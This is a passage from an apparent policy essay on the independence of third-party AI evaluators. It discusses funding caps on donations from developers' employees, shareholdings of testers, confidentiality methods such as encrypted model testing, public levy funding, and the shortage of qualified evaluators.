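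Fernhill can do the work after disclosing these ties if Orrin's engineers are the only people who will use the result. Orrin has a strong reason to want an accurate answer, because an inaccurate one would lead it to waste money fixing the wrong faults.

If Orrin wants to quote the result at its launch, Fernhill has to bar the tester with shares from scoring anything or helping to write the conclusions. It also has to take the tester in job talks off the project at once and have a colleague review the work she has already done, including when she gave up on a test and what she left out. Fernhill would still be over the 25 per cent income cap. To meet it, Fernhill could raise its other income from $6 million to $12 million, or accept only $2 million from Orrin's employees and lose a fifth of its budget.

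Under the limit for release decisions, Orrin's employees could give Fernhill only about $670,000 if its other income stayed the same. Fernhill would lose a third of its budget, and the loss of expertise could outweigh the gain in independence. However, if Fernhill also did $4 million of work for the levy fund, its other income would be $10 million, and it could accept up to $1.1 million from Orrin's employees. Its budget would then be larger than before, with no more than a tenth coming from any one developer's staff.

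Until Fernhill is under the cap, it can't judge Orrin's competitors for public claims or release decisions either. A competitor would reasonably worry about an evaluator that gets 40 per cent of its money from Orrin's employees, so the restriction makes sense even though it seems harsh. Fernhill could still run tests for another evaluator that draws the conclusions, much as the heart associations let experts with conflicts of interest join a discussion but not vote.

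Fernhill's finances are plausible. Transluce got 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees, so it too would exceed the 25 per cent cap. If its other income stayed the same, it would have to turn down a little under a third of those gifts. METR seems likely to meet the cap, although its donors' shareholdings would need checking. But it would have had to remove from that assessment the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. Neither result means that the organisation's published findings are wrong.

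### Can outsiders keep secrets?

Guaranteed access puts developers' most valuable information at risk, and they will object to it for that reason, but evaluators already manage this risk. METR (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Similarly, companies planning a takeover use "clean teams", who see the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

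Technology can also protect both sides' confidential information. AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains how this worked. Both parties first approved the code. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a secure part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

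This method protects secrets but doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The method also works better for a fixed set of questions than for investigating how a company makes decisions, which requires interviews and internal documents. For such investigations, developers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks, as they already do with lawyers and accountants.

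### What if the public payer has its own interests?

A government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or want a foreign competitor's model to look dangerous. It may also dislike evaluators for political reasons, such as their ties to effective altruism. Having a minister, rather than the developer, choose evaluators would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The levy should follow a formula set in law. Assigning evaluations by random draw would leave officials with little say over who gets each one. Officials could still influence which evaluators get into the pool, so a separate body should handle accreditation and publish its reasons for rejecting any applicant. Evaluators would also need an equal right to publish findings that embarrass the government or a developer.

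Another option is to use funders whose interests conflict. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. A fund for AI evaluation could combine a levy on developers with public money, though this would help less if the government and the developers wanted the same result.

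### Would anyone qualify?

The hardest objection to answer is that strict independence rules could exclude most of the people who know how to evaluate frontier AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees doing this work. Many other experts have worked for a developer and still own shares in it.

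Their own compromise proposal bans only lead auditors from owning shares directly and relies on disclosure for everyone else. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task but couldn't lead the audit. Auditors would have to justify and prominently disclose any exception to normal practice.

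The subcontractor idea is good because someone who built a developer's monitoring system can explain how it works and where it might fail without deciding whether it is good enough. But the proposal is too lenient on shares. A tester who isn't the lead can still decide when to stop searching for a dangerous ability, and the lead may never learn what the tester would have found with another week's work. Disclosing the tester's shares wouldn't fix this. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would find stricter rules inconvenient, but their concern about scarce experts is still real.

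Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could act as a "front" for a conflicted subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the lead a reason to check the work but doesn't ensure she has the time or knowledge to do so. It would be safer to divide the work by how much judgement it requires. Experts with shares could explain systems, build tools and suggest extra tests, while people without shares would decide when to stop, score the results and write the conclusions.

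Many former employees have shares only because they can't sell them. A law could require an unlisted developer to buy the vested shares of anyone who joins an accredited evaluator, or to find another buyer, at the price of its most recent share sale. This should be practical for a large developer, since OpenAI has already arranged for its employees to sell billions of dollars of shares. Some people would choose to keep their shares and give up the evaluator job because they expected the price to rise.

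More people would also enter the field if the work were steady. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER AI Act would make independent verification a profession by creating a market for it. Most of the experts now work for developers. A levy could also pay for training, and Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training and new evaluators.

The smaller the pool of accredited evaluators, the more likely it is that conflicts of interest will disqualify all of them. If each evaluator had a 50 per cent chance of a disqualifying tie to a particular developer, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that none could take the job in a pool of three, and under 2 per cent in a pool of six. The real chances are probably higher, because evaluators often share funders and hire from the same companies. The rules for release decisions should therefore wait until the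 pool has at least six members, but the rules for public claims could apply in the meantime.

Even then, evaluating a new kind of risk might require an expert whom the rules exclude. The fund could grant a waiver for one evaluation if it published the reason and had a second team check the expert's work. If no acceptable evaluator were available, the report should say that nobody had independently evaluated that risk, and the regulator would have to decide whether the release could wait.
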